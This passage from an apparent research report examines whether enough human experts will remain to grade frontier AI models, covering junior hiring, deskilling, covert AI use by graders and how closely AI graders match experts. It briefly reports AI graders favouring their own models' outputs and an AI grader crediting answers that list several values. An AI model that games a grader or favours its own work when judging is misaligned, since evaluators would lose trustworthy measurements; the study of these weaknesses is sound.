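The 2025 review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* found no broad transformation of the labour market. This finding is compatible with a large fall in junior hiring, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample.

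American employers have probably cut junior hiring in occupations exposed to AI, and AI probably accounts for some of the cut. Even the largest estimate implies a modest effect by 2036. If every intake since 2023 had been 19% smaller, the profession in the opening example would have about 3% fewer people with ten years' experience in 2036 and 12% fewer in 2046. Evaluators would notice the effect within ten years only if the cuts grew much larger or extended to older workers.

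### Software, law, finance and medicine

The payroll figures do not apply equally to every profession that supplies graders. Most new lawyers and doctors start work at 25 or later, and for workers aged 26 to 30 the unadjusted gap is only 5%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also list lawyers among the desk jobs with relatively low exposure to AI. The study is therefore poor evidence that law firms are already hiring fewer associates, although AI may still remove the income that pays for associates' training, as Garicano argues.

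Accounting and finance are more exposed, at least in lower-level jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues rank bookkeeping and auditing clerks among the relatively exposed occupations, but clerks are not accountants, and an evaluation would seldom use them as graders. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) warns against treating the original 13% figure as a forecast for investment banking or accounting. It still considers the result relevant, because junior finance jobs consist largely of searching, drafting and basic analysis, and a bank can now get the same output from fewer juniors.

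The supply of students is also shrinking in software. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports that enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at American four-year colleges in autumn 2026 and by 10.4% at graduate level. First-year students who chose another subject that autumn would have graduated around 2030 and had five or six years' experience by 2036, about the average for METR's human baseliners.

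Software is also a very large profession, so evaluators could still find enough people for most tasks with a tenth fewer new graduates. The fall matters more for specialties such as compiler design or cryptography, which few students reach.

Enrolment in health subjects, by contrast, rose by 6.2% at four-year colleges and by 2.0% at graduate level. These subjects include nursing and public health, so the rise doesn't mean 6% more doctors. The number of new American specialists depends mainly on how many training posts hospitals offer, which reached a record of about 43,000 in 2025. AI has little influence on that number in the short run, because public money pays for many of the posts and the law requires doctors to complete this training.

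### Whether students still want to enter

Employers and universities can offer places that nobody takes. *As AI pushes students to reconsider majors, universities struggle to adapt* (Cochran, 2026) cites a survey by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation in which 47% of American college students had thought "a great deal" or "a fair amount" about changing their major because of AI. Far fewer will have changed it. The fall in computing enrolment is better evidence because it reflects what students did, but a weak job market for programmers and the loss of foreign graduate students probably also contributed to it.

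More direct evidence comes from people who have already started training in mathematics. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions in September and early October. When asked how the chance of staying in academic mathematics had changed over the previous couple of months, 69.9% said it had fallen.

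The question doesn't measure how far a respondent's likelihood of staying fell, so someone who went from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone who has decided to leave. Brandenberger and colleagues describe the survey as an informal temperature check. They sent it through departments' email lists and group chats, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Nearly all the answers came in before OpenAI posted its 722 manuscripts on 6 October, and all of them before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, so a survey now might well find more pessimism.

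Many of these respondents would have left academia anyway, since perhaps 30% of people with mathematics doctorates get a permanent post. If AI mostly draws away people who would not have got one, the number of future professors will hardly change. The loss would be greater if the strongest students left, which they might, because they have the best offers elsewhere.

The written answers suggest two ways AI could reduce the number of mathematicians. First, universities may fund AI use instead of junior researchers. One respondent compared $2,000 of AI use for a professor with $40,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher and doubted that administrators would choose the researcher. Second, AI could solve the problems that beginners now learn from. Another respondent's first paper came from a tedious calculation that an older student needed for a follow-up to his own work. AI could now do that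 calculation easily, but the respondent learned from it and gained a mentor for the rest of the doctorate.

One respondent found it equally plausible that AI would reduce the demand for mathematicians or that it would increase demand because the field would need more of them to keep up. An increase would help evaluators if universities paid people to read and judge proofs. But another respondent might prefer to leave if the job came to mean doing mathematics mainly through AI, so a field could have jobs judging AI work and still struggle to fill them.

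### Faster training

Smaller intakes would matter less if each person became an expert sooner. In the opening example, cutting the time needed from ten years to seven would fully offset the halved intake in 2036. Three more half-size intakes would qualify by then, adding the equivalent of 1.5 full-size intakes, which is as many as had been lost. By 2046 the number of experts would still be 25% lower, because most of the people who qualify would come from half-size intakes.

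Evidence that AI can speed up training this much is thin. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* draws on a study of customer support in which an AI assistant raised productivity on average and helped novices far more than experienced staff. The study attributes this to the assistant passing on the best workers' methods. A junior analyst with a similar tool could immediately see good examples, earlier analyses and explanations that beginners used to pick up from colleagues over months.

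This supports faster progress at the start of a career. It doesn't show that anyone reaches the level of a professional with ten years' experience in only seven, and customer support has no close equivalent of the unusual cases that expert graders are paid to judge. Higher output with an assistant is also different from learning, because a novice who copies a good suggestion produces better work that day but may be no better at spotting a bad one.

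Simulation has a clearer advantage for training graders, because an instructor can include the errors that trainees need to recognise. A trainee accountant might see a particular kind of fraud once in five years at work, but could study twenty simulated cases of it in a week. Whether that produces sound judgment depends on how closely the cases resemble real ones, which Catalini and colleagues call σ but do not measure.

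An evaluator could count training time as saved only if trainees, working without AI, graded unfamiliar work as well as people with several more years of experience.

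## Whether experts keep the ability to judge without AI

A headcount of experts includes people who could once judge work in their field unaided but now need an AI model to do it. If that model makes the same mistakes as the one they are grading, it will mark wrong answers as correct and the experts will pass them.

### How shared errors defeat a second opinion

Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, and an organiser accepts an answer only if every grader accepts it. Experts who work alone each wrongly accept 20 of them, and their mistakes are independent. Other experts all consult the same AI assistant, which makes the same mistakes as the model on 10 of the answers, so they all accept those 10. Each of them wrongly accepts only 5% of the other 90.

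| Number of graders | Wrong answers accepted, graders working alone | Wrong answers accepted, graders using the same assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 14.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 10.0 |

A single grader does better with the assistant, but two assisted graders let through two and a half times as many errors as two unassisted graders. Adding a third assisted grader hardly helps. The assisted pair also give the same verdict on 91% of the wrong answers, compared with 68% for the unassisted pair, so an organiser who relied on inter-rater agreement would choose the worse panel.

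These figures are invented, and real experts share some mistakes even without AI because they learned from the same textbooks. With these miss rates, the assisted pair would do better if the assistant shared fewer than about 4 of the model's 100 mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that people do converge in this way. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites work by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice made each person more accurate but made their answers more alike, so groups lost much of the knowledge that their members had and the AI lacked. Yao also cites a study by Jussupow and colleagues in which both novice doctors and experienced radiologists made more misdiagnoses with wrong AI advice than with no advice.

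### Developers who preferred not to work without AI

Graders also have to be willing to work without AI. METR found that some developers were unwilling to do so when it repeated a trial of how much AI speeds up programming. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. The second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group, who had a median of ten years' experience. They listed tasks from their own projects, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, and the developers recorded how long they took. METR collected data on more than 800 tasks.

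This time the returning developers were an estimated 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new recruits were an estimated 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR doesn't trust either estimate, because the developers had too much influence over which tasks it could measure. Between 30% and 50% of the developers it surveyed said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, though the share of tasks held back could be much smaller. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when METR forbade AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. If AI would have saved the most time on these missing tasks, the true speedup is larger than METR measured.

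None of this shows that the developers had lost the ability to program by hand. One of them avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. This developer apparently expected to be able to finish the tasks without AI, but did not want to spend 18 more hours on each.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so the reluctance is harder to interpret. A developer whose time is worth $100 an hour would gain $900 from those 18 extra hours at the old rate and lose $900 at the new one. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR believes that developers' higher expectations of AI were the main reason and the pay cut was a lesser one. But pay and AI tools changed together, so the trial can't separate their effects. METR could separate them by offering a random half of the developers the old rate.

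Some developers refused to take part when METR repeated its study, but by February 2026 the trial had been running for months and had produced the estimates above. *Developers won't work without AI anymore* (The Next Web, 2026) overstated the problem by reporting that METR tried to repeat the study that month and could not because developers refused.

The trial suggests that evaluators will find fewer experts willing to work without AI, at least at $50 an hour. Higher pay would probably bring some back, and METR is considering it along with shorter, more intensive sessions. Neither change would help if experts had lost the ability to judge without AI.

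### Doctors before and after AI

The best-known evidence that experts can lose this ability comes from Polish endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after clinics introduced software that highlights possible growths. Yao reports that doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the change and 22.4% after. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, a review, gives the later figure as 22.1% and a p-value of 0.006, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the study did not randomly assign patients or timing, so a change in which patients had a colonoscopy without AI could account for some of the fall.

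A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table gives the share of procedures in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
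|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's unaided detection rate differed significantly between the first phase and the last.

The trial is too small to rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase. The doctors also all went through the phases in the same order, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden some loss of skill among the less experienced.

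*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later did better without it. The study included only six doctors, so the difference could easily reflect who was in each group.

### Patent lawyers who reviewed drafts unaided

Finding a polyp takes quick visual attention, while most graders of frontier models have to follow an argument. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer comparison, an experiment that randomly gave some of 133 American patent lawyers an AI drafting assistant for three months. Other attorneys scored the work without knowing which lawyers had the assistant. The assistant improved drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90, according to *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting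 skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026).

At the end, all the lawyers reviewed and marked up a patent without AI, a task similar to grading. Those who had used the assistant scored 0.32 standard deviations higher overall, according to The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026). Senior lawyers gained 0.45, enough to move an average lawyer from the 50th percentile to about the 67th. Juniors (those with less than seven years' experience) showed no average gain, but more of them did very well or very badly. Autor and colleagues think AI helped some juniors learn and, for others, did the work they would have learned from.

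The result for seniors is encouraging, since they are the people evaluators would hire today, but the result for juniors is much less certain. According to a Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), only 24 juniors completed the unaided review, and just 7 of them had worked without the assistant. With groups that small, the margin of error is roughly 0.9 standard deviations either way, twice the gain among seniors, so the study could have missed a large benefit or a large loss.

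Of the original 133 lawyers, 42 did not complete the experiment. If those who struggled without AI were more likely to leave, the results look better than they should. Google supplied the assistant, paid for the experiment, and employs six of the seven researchers. Three months is also short compared with the decade to 2036.

### What novices learn with AI

Trials with novices give more mixed results. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and the AI group scored about 4 points lower, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% difference. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

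The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the part of the quiz closest to grading. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to people without AI running into more errors and having to fix them themselves. Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

| How the programmer used AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% |
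| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% |
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% |
| Relied on AI to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% |

The groups are very small, and the programmers chose their own approach. Those who asked for explanations may have been stronger or more curious, and would have scored well anyway. The session took about an hour, so the trial measures how people start learning something new rather than whether experts forget what they know.

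In another trial, reported in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 participants wrote programs with AI help and 26 without. The AI group remembered less at the end of the session, and the gap was the same 48 hours later, when 41% of the AI group could not recall a single line of code, compared with 4% of the others. But on one task the AI group worked for only 5.9 minutes on average, compared with 11.4 for the group without AI. Some of the gap in memory may come from spending less time on the problem, which a teacher could fix by assigning another problem.

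Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, kept the time about equal and got the opposite result. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject and write an essay, with or without AI. All the students then immediately took a test without AI, and those who had been allowed to use AI earlier scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, although chance could more easily explain that smaller difference. The average effect across 14 other experiments on AI and learning was also positive, at 0.19 standard deviations.

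The few students who had AI do the work for them gained least. Graders rated their first essays 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but they had lost that advantage when they wrote without AI a week later. So a good piece of AI-assisted work is weak evidence that its author could judge a similar piece without AI.

Using AI improved people's later unaided work in other fields too. *Coach not crutch* (2025) found that people who practised writing with an AI tool improved more on a test the next day than people who practised without one. A trial found that law students who had used AI showed better legal reasoning even after they lost access to it. The researchers concede on Leiter Reports (2026) that one reason for the improvement may be that they divided the work into highly structured steps, which a law firm would not do.

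Whether people keep a skill can also depend on the design of the tool. Yao cites a trial in high school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues in which ordinary ChatGPT raised practice grades by 48% but lowered grades by 17% on exams taken without AI. A version that gave hints raised practice grades without lowering exam grades.

Most of these trials lasted an hour or a few weeks and tested beginners on modest tasks. Yao used records from Codeforces, a practice and contest website, to follow 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so looked for signs of it, such as more problems solved on the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, programmers who showed these signs more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points, a shortfall equal to 6% of the average gain. But among recent entrants who had qualified for an elite contest that bans AI, those whose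 practice had shifted most towards this pattern tended to be on higher-scoring teams.

Solving a problem on the first attempt can also be a sign of skill, so Yao's measure is imprecise. Still, the pattern fits the trials, in which people who used AI to understand a problem did better than those who used it to avoid one. The elite programmers had all passed qualifying rounds without AI. Evaluators could also select graders with a supervised test on unfamiliar work, taken without AI, instead of relying on degrees or portfolios that AI may have helped produce.

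### Graders who hand their work to AI

Someone who passes such a test may still use AI once the paid work begins. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The rate for expert graders could be lower, because these workers were not specialists and summaries are easy to delegate to a model.

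Skilled workers also use AI when told not to. In a pilot for their trial, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings in the next pilot, about 25% still did. If a quarter of graders behaved this way, 58% of three-person panels would include at least one AI user, and 16% would include at least two.

Peer review at machine-learning conferences is closer to frontier grading, because researchers judge new work in their own field. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang et al., 2024) estimated that language models had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for four AI conferences. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline. In late 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells AI detection software, classified about 21% of the reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference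 as fully AI-generated.

These estimates used different methods, so they don't give a reliable growth rate. They also measure who wrote the text, but a reviewer may reach a verdict alone and then have AI write it up. Conference reviewers are mostly unpaid and have several papers to read by a deadline. A well-paid grader with enough time has less reason than they do to hand the work to AI.

### Detection and supervision

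Detection software can estimate how common AI writing is across thousands of reviews, but it is much less useful for accusing one person. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, Pangram's detector flagged 86% of the text from students who had AI do their work, but also 6.6% of the text from students who were not allowed to use AI. If those rates applied to 1,000 grading reports, 50 of them written by AI, the detector would flag about 43 of the AI-written reports and 63 of the other 950, so most accusations would be false. The real false-alarm rate may be lower, since a few students who were not allowed to use AI may have used it anyway.

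*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes detection as too unreliable and unfair to base measurements on. The Signal mentions Stanford research in which detectors wrongly labelled more than 60% of essays by non-native English speakers as AI-written. Such errors would be a serious problem for an organiser who recruits specialists worldwide. Detectors also need prose to examine, so they can't catch a grader who only copies an AI model's score out of ten.

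Asking graders whether they used AI is not reliable either. In Contractor and Reyes's records, 29% of the students who were allowed AI had it draft text, but only 17% said so. These students had permission, so graders who were breaking a rule would probably be even less likely to admit it.

Supervision is better at preventing forbidden AI use. Shen and Tamkin found none after moving their trial to a platform that let them record participants' screens. The new platform also had different workers, so the recordings may not be the only reason. Contractor and Reyes put supervisors in the room and saw almost no AI use among students who were not allowed to use it.

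Short grading sessions take little extra work to supervise. One supervisor watching ten graders adds a tenth to the total hours. But if a specialist in Seoul and another in São Paulo can only work at different times, each may need a supervisor, which doubles the hours. A screen recording wouldn't show a phone on the desk, and few experts would accept being watched for the several days it can take to check a long proof.

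For that kind of work, organisers could mix in a few answers with known errors that popular AI models don't detect. With five such answers, a grader who catches 80% of these errors unaided would accept all five only about once in 3,000 times, while a grader who copied an AI model's verdicts would accept them every time. The organisers would have to find new errors as models improve, and experts would have to confirm that each one is an error.

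## How closely AI graders match human experts

If AI graders were as reliable as experts, evaluators would need people mainly to write tasks and settle answer keys. How much human grading is still needed depends on how closely AI graders match experts on each kind of work.

An AI grader receives instructions, the output to judge and usually some supporting material, and returns a verdict. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes graders that only read these inputs from newer ones that run explicit checks before deciding.

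The supporting material an AI grader receives depends on the grading method. In a comparison, the AI grader sees two outputs for the same task and picks the better one or calls a tie. With a rubric, it decides whether an output meets each criterion, and a program adds up the points. With an answer key, it decides only whether the model's answer means the same as the expert's. This takes much less judgment than a comparison because an expert has already worked out the answer.

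For narrow checks, AI graders can agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), two people checked about 100 answers to questions about past conversations. They agreed with each other 92.7% of the time, and the AI grader agreed with one of them 92.9% of the time and with the other 90.6%.

### Why the target is below 100%

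Experts often disagree about open-ended work, so no AI grader could agree with all of them. Suppose two experts each pick the better of two reports 82% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

**Agreement = 0.82² + 0.18² = about 70%**

If each expert is right 82% of the time, an AI grader that was always right would agree with each of them only 82% of the time, and one that was right 74% of the time would agree about 65% of the time. Researchers therefore compare an AI grader's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other. An AI grader that makes fewer mistakes than the experts can agree with them more often than they agree with each other.

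A high agreement percentage can also mean very little. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, points out that an AI grader that marks every criterion as met will score well if outputs meet most criteria. If outputs meet 80% of the criteria, the grader will be right 80% of the time without catching a single failure. Two common measures account for this. Cohen's kappa is 0 when two graders agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Macro F1 averages how well a grader handles met and unmet criteria, so missing the failures lowers the score.

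### GDPval's grader

The full version of GDPval has 1,320 tasks. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of the professionals who applied to write them, and each task went through five human reviews on average. For the 220 public tasks, OpenAI trained an AI grader based on GPT-5 to imitate the experts' blind comparisons.

Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement on one piece of work is:

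**Agreement = 1 − |expert's verdict − AI grader's verdict|**

When one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner, that counts as half an agreement. On average, the AI grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. The gap is larger than it looks, because an AI grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. Measured from 50%, the AI grader's score is about three quarters of the way to the experts' score.

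The AI grader matched experts less well when grading work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to self-preference, the tendency of models to favour their own outputs. Lower agreement is consistent with self-preference but doesn't prove it, because it doesn't show whether the errors favoured those models. They excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the AI grader could not judge them reliably. The grader had no internet access, could run only Python, and struggled with sounds other than speech.

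In the original results, experts rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues later put the top model at about 74%, and heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* reports a score of 84.9% for that model in 2026. Once models usually win, comparing them with a professional is less useful for determining which model is best.

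Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, therefore directly compares the models' work on the 220 tasks. The first version of this comparison used Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the only grader, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now describes a panel of graders. With AI graders, the company can rank a new model without hiring experts, and a panel depends less on one model's biases. But the graders on a panel may still make the same mistakes, as Kohli's nine AI graders often did.

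### Objective criteria

*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) used GDPval's agreement formula to test a newer AI grader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. MKA is a Google DeepMind evaluation of 200 professional tasks that involve drawings, maps, scans and charts. The AI grader opens the files a model has produced, views their pages as images and checks the formulas in spreadsheets. Three experts marked one model's output on each of 50 tasks.

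In MKA, the AI grader agreed with the experts on 96.2% of criteria, and the experts agreed with each other on 99.8%. MKA's criteria cover things like computed values, tolerances and required fields, so they are far more objective than GDPval's comparisons. The figures therefore don't show how much AI graders have improved since 2025.

This depended on work that experts did in advance. For each task, one expert spent three to eight hours gathering the files, solving the task and writing a rubric, which had 71 criteria on average. The whole evaluation therefore took between 600 and 1,600 hours to prepare, not counting review. A reliable AI grader removes the need for experts to mark all 14,284 criteria for each new model, which would take about 11,900 hours for 50 models at a minute per criterion.

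Its mistakes were uneven. The AI grader passed 7.1% of the criteria that most experts had failed, and failed 2.1% of those that most experts had passed. If these rates were the same for every model, they would slightly narrow the gaps between models:

| Criteria the model really meets | Criteria the AI grader says it meets |
|---|---|
| 90% | 88.8% |
| 60% | 61.6% |

The order would stay correct, but it could change if one model's style led to more of these errors than another's. For example, the AI grader sometimes gave credit for a correct value in the output even though the model had settled on a different one. A model that lists several possible values could benefit from this.

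Google DeepMind chose an OpenAI model as the grader to avoid favouring its own Gemini models. The grader did not obviously favour OpenAI's models, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came last of the four models tested. However, a neutral grader might have put Astra further behind.

### Executive decisions

Business decisions rarely have a computed value to check. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 experts wrote 413 questions about European business, based on cases they had worked on. Two experts then graded each response from six models by scoring it on five qualities, checking it against a list of 5 to 10 requirements, and ranking it against the others. Grading all six responses to a question took one expert about five hours, and the whole evaluation took more than 4,000 hours.

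A response counted as solving a question if it averaged at least 3 out of 5 on the rubric and met at least 60% of the checklist. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the questions. Human experts solved 92.4% of a subset of 33 questions. But the design favoured the humans. The question writers had to rewrite each question until an AI model met no more than 60% of its checklist, which took about 30 attempts on average. The human answers also came from these question writers, who had written the checklists.

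Arnal and colleagues also had another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, mark all the responses. They used Kendall's τ to measure how similarly two graders ranked the six models. τ is the share of pairs of models that the graders ranked in the same order minus the share they ranked in the opposite order.

| Based on | Two experts | AI grader and one expert | AI grader and experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|
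| Direct ranking | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Rubric | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Checklist | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.34 means two experts put about 67% of pairs in the same order. The AI grader and an expert agreed on the order of about 74%.

Arnal and colleagues call this advantage an artefact, because the AI grader exaggerated the differences between models. Its average rubric scores were 4.54 for Claude Fable 5 and 2.72 for Mistral Large, compared with 4.14 and 3.04 from the experts. But τ depends only on order, so exaggerating the differences can't raise it. A likelier explanation is that the AI grader was more consistent from question to question, while each expert had individual preferences. That consistency helps show which model is best on average, but it could hide the questions on which a usually strong model does badly.

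The AI grader ranked the six models in the same order as the experts on both the rubric and the checklist, so it would have been enough for a simple ranking. It was less suitable for deciding whether a model met a professional standard, because its average checklist scores were up to 10.6 points lower than the experts'.

Experts could also have produced the ranking in much less time. Arnal and colleagues found that about 100 questions were enough to separate each model from the next with reasonable confidence, which would have taken the experts around 1,000 hours. They expect adding new models to become harder as they lose access to the original experts, so the AI grader may be most useful for keeping the evaluation going.

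Other tasks that require judgment show a similar pattern. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), AI and human scores were within ten percentage points in 40% of cases, compared with 46.7% for two humans, and the AI grader was 6.4 points more lenient on average. *SteuerLLM* (2026), a study of German tax law, found that people disagreed substantially about individual statements, while the AI grader followed their average closely (τ = 0.72), though the sample was only 59 statements.

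### Rubrics in science and medicine

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents an OpenAI evaluation with 160 public questions. Of these, 100 are short-answer questions at the level of international science olympiads. The other 60 are research problems in physics, chemistry and biology, each with a 10-point rubric, and an answer needs at least 7 points to count as a success. GPT-5 grades the answers.

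Wang and colleagues say that AI verdicts "did not meaningfully differ" from human ones under the rubric, but they give no agreement rate with this claim. Small differences in grading matter because an answer needs 7 points to pass. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 25% of the research problems, but that would rise to about 33% if a slightly more generous grader moved five of its answers from 6 points to 7.

GPT-5 also graded its own answers, and it tied with GPT-5.2 for first place on the research problems. Favoring its own answers may have raised its score. But the question writers discarded or changed problems that OpenAI's models did well on, which made the evaluation harder for those models than for their competitors.

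Medicine offers much more data. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries contributed to it, according to OpenAI Forum's *Introducing HealthBench*. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports that physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench. It also reports that the original AI grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians, close to physicians' agreement with each other.

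Later studies used parts of the same data to test other graders. *MeditronFO* (2026) examined 29,511 judgments and found that Gemma-4-31B, a fairly small open model, scored 0.698, while physicians scored 0.672 when compared with each other. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts HealthBench for Japan, AI graders scored lower than physicians on 52 cases, at 0.667 to 0.674 compared with 0.728. The larger sample is better evidence and suggests that AI graders are already about as good as an individual physician at applying these criteria.

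But that is a modest standard, because in the Japanese project two physicians agreed on only 75.6% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.51. Their total scores for the same answer differed by 0.235 on average, where full marks are 1.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found no AI grader detectably better or worse than physicians, but its sample left out many hard cases because it excluded judgments on which physicians were evenly split. Where only two physicians had given a verdict, the sample therefore included only cases on which they agreed. Three AI graders in the study were 7 to 11 points less accurate when the answer was not in English, though there were only 36 such answers.

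### Severity, length and other biases

Two AI graders can agree with experts about equally well and still give a model different scores. When Gemma-4-31B graded an OpenAI model on one version of HealthBench, the score was 6.4 points lower than OpenAI's published score, which used GPT-4.1 as the grader. *EvidenceAgentBench* cites a case where replacing the AI grader changed pass rates by 9 to 22 points for three of four models. Human graders also vary in severity, but an organiser still can't assume that a newer AI grader will mark to the same standard as the old one.

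More capable AI graders do not necessarily grade more like people. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compares AI graders with teaching assistants on student projects worth 100 points.

| AI grader | Average difference from the teaching assistants' marks | Correlation with their marks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | −48.1 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −41.2 | 0.74 |
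| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −10.2 | 0.69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −6.3 | 0.46 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest to the teaching assistants' average mark but was the worst of the four AI graders at telling strong projects from weak ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best at this, but it marked about 41 points lower than the assistants did. The assistants may have been generous, and the AI graders used a slightly different rubric and had no report on whether the students' code ran. A steady difference of 41 points is easy to correct with a few human marks, unlike errors in ranking the projects.

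Other biases are less predictable. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists sensitivity to the wording of instructions and to the order of the outputs. An organiser can reduce the order effect by running each comparison twice, with the outputs swapped the second time.

Length is harder to correct for. *InclusionMed* (2026) uses length-adjusted scores because the length of a response can influence automated marks. But *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that removing an AI grader's preference for length made it worse at picking the best summaries on one dataset, because people had also preferred longer summaries in that dataset. An organiser needs human verdicts to tell whether a grader's preference for length is a bias or reflects quality.

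Agreement among AI graders can't replace human verdicts. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without using human labels made AI graders agree more with each other but not more with people.

### Training a grader on experts' verdicts

Organisers can instead adjust an AI grader until its verdicts match the experts'. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) did this for answers about the news in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*. The team first interviewed senior experts about their reasoning on sample answers and turned that reasoning into written standards. Other experts applied the standards to more answers, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The team then revised the AI grader to match the settled verdicts and tested it on examples not used in the revisions.

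One task was to sort each cited source into one of six types, such as scholarly or commercial. Agreement between two experts was 0.83 on Krippendorff's α, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. The AI grader had an F1 of 0.81 against the settled verdicts. In judging whether an answer was politically neutral, the experts had an α of 0.72 and the AI grader had an F1 of 0.86. The AI grader was therefore fairly accurate, but because α and F1 are different scales, we can't tell from these results whether it was as consistent as an expert.

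Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents to build graders from a short description of the task. The calibrated grader had a kappa of 0.79 with the experts at identifying poor sources, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the agents' graders. This comparison probably overstates the value of the expert labels, because the agents had never seen the written standards and had to guess what counts as a poor source. A fairer test would give an uncalibrated model the standards but no labels.

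Even the calibrated grader's ratings of the overall quality of an answer's sources had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' ratings. The grader could help an organiser find individual bad citations, but it did not reliably identify which answers had the best sources.

Calibration replaces repeated marking with one-off work. Goldfarb and colleagues spent several hundred hours on interviews across several fields, and they would need new experts and standards for each new field. A large profession could easily supply these experts, but in a field with few experts, the interviews, labels and final rulings might require the same people who would otherwise do the marking.

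### The twofold limit

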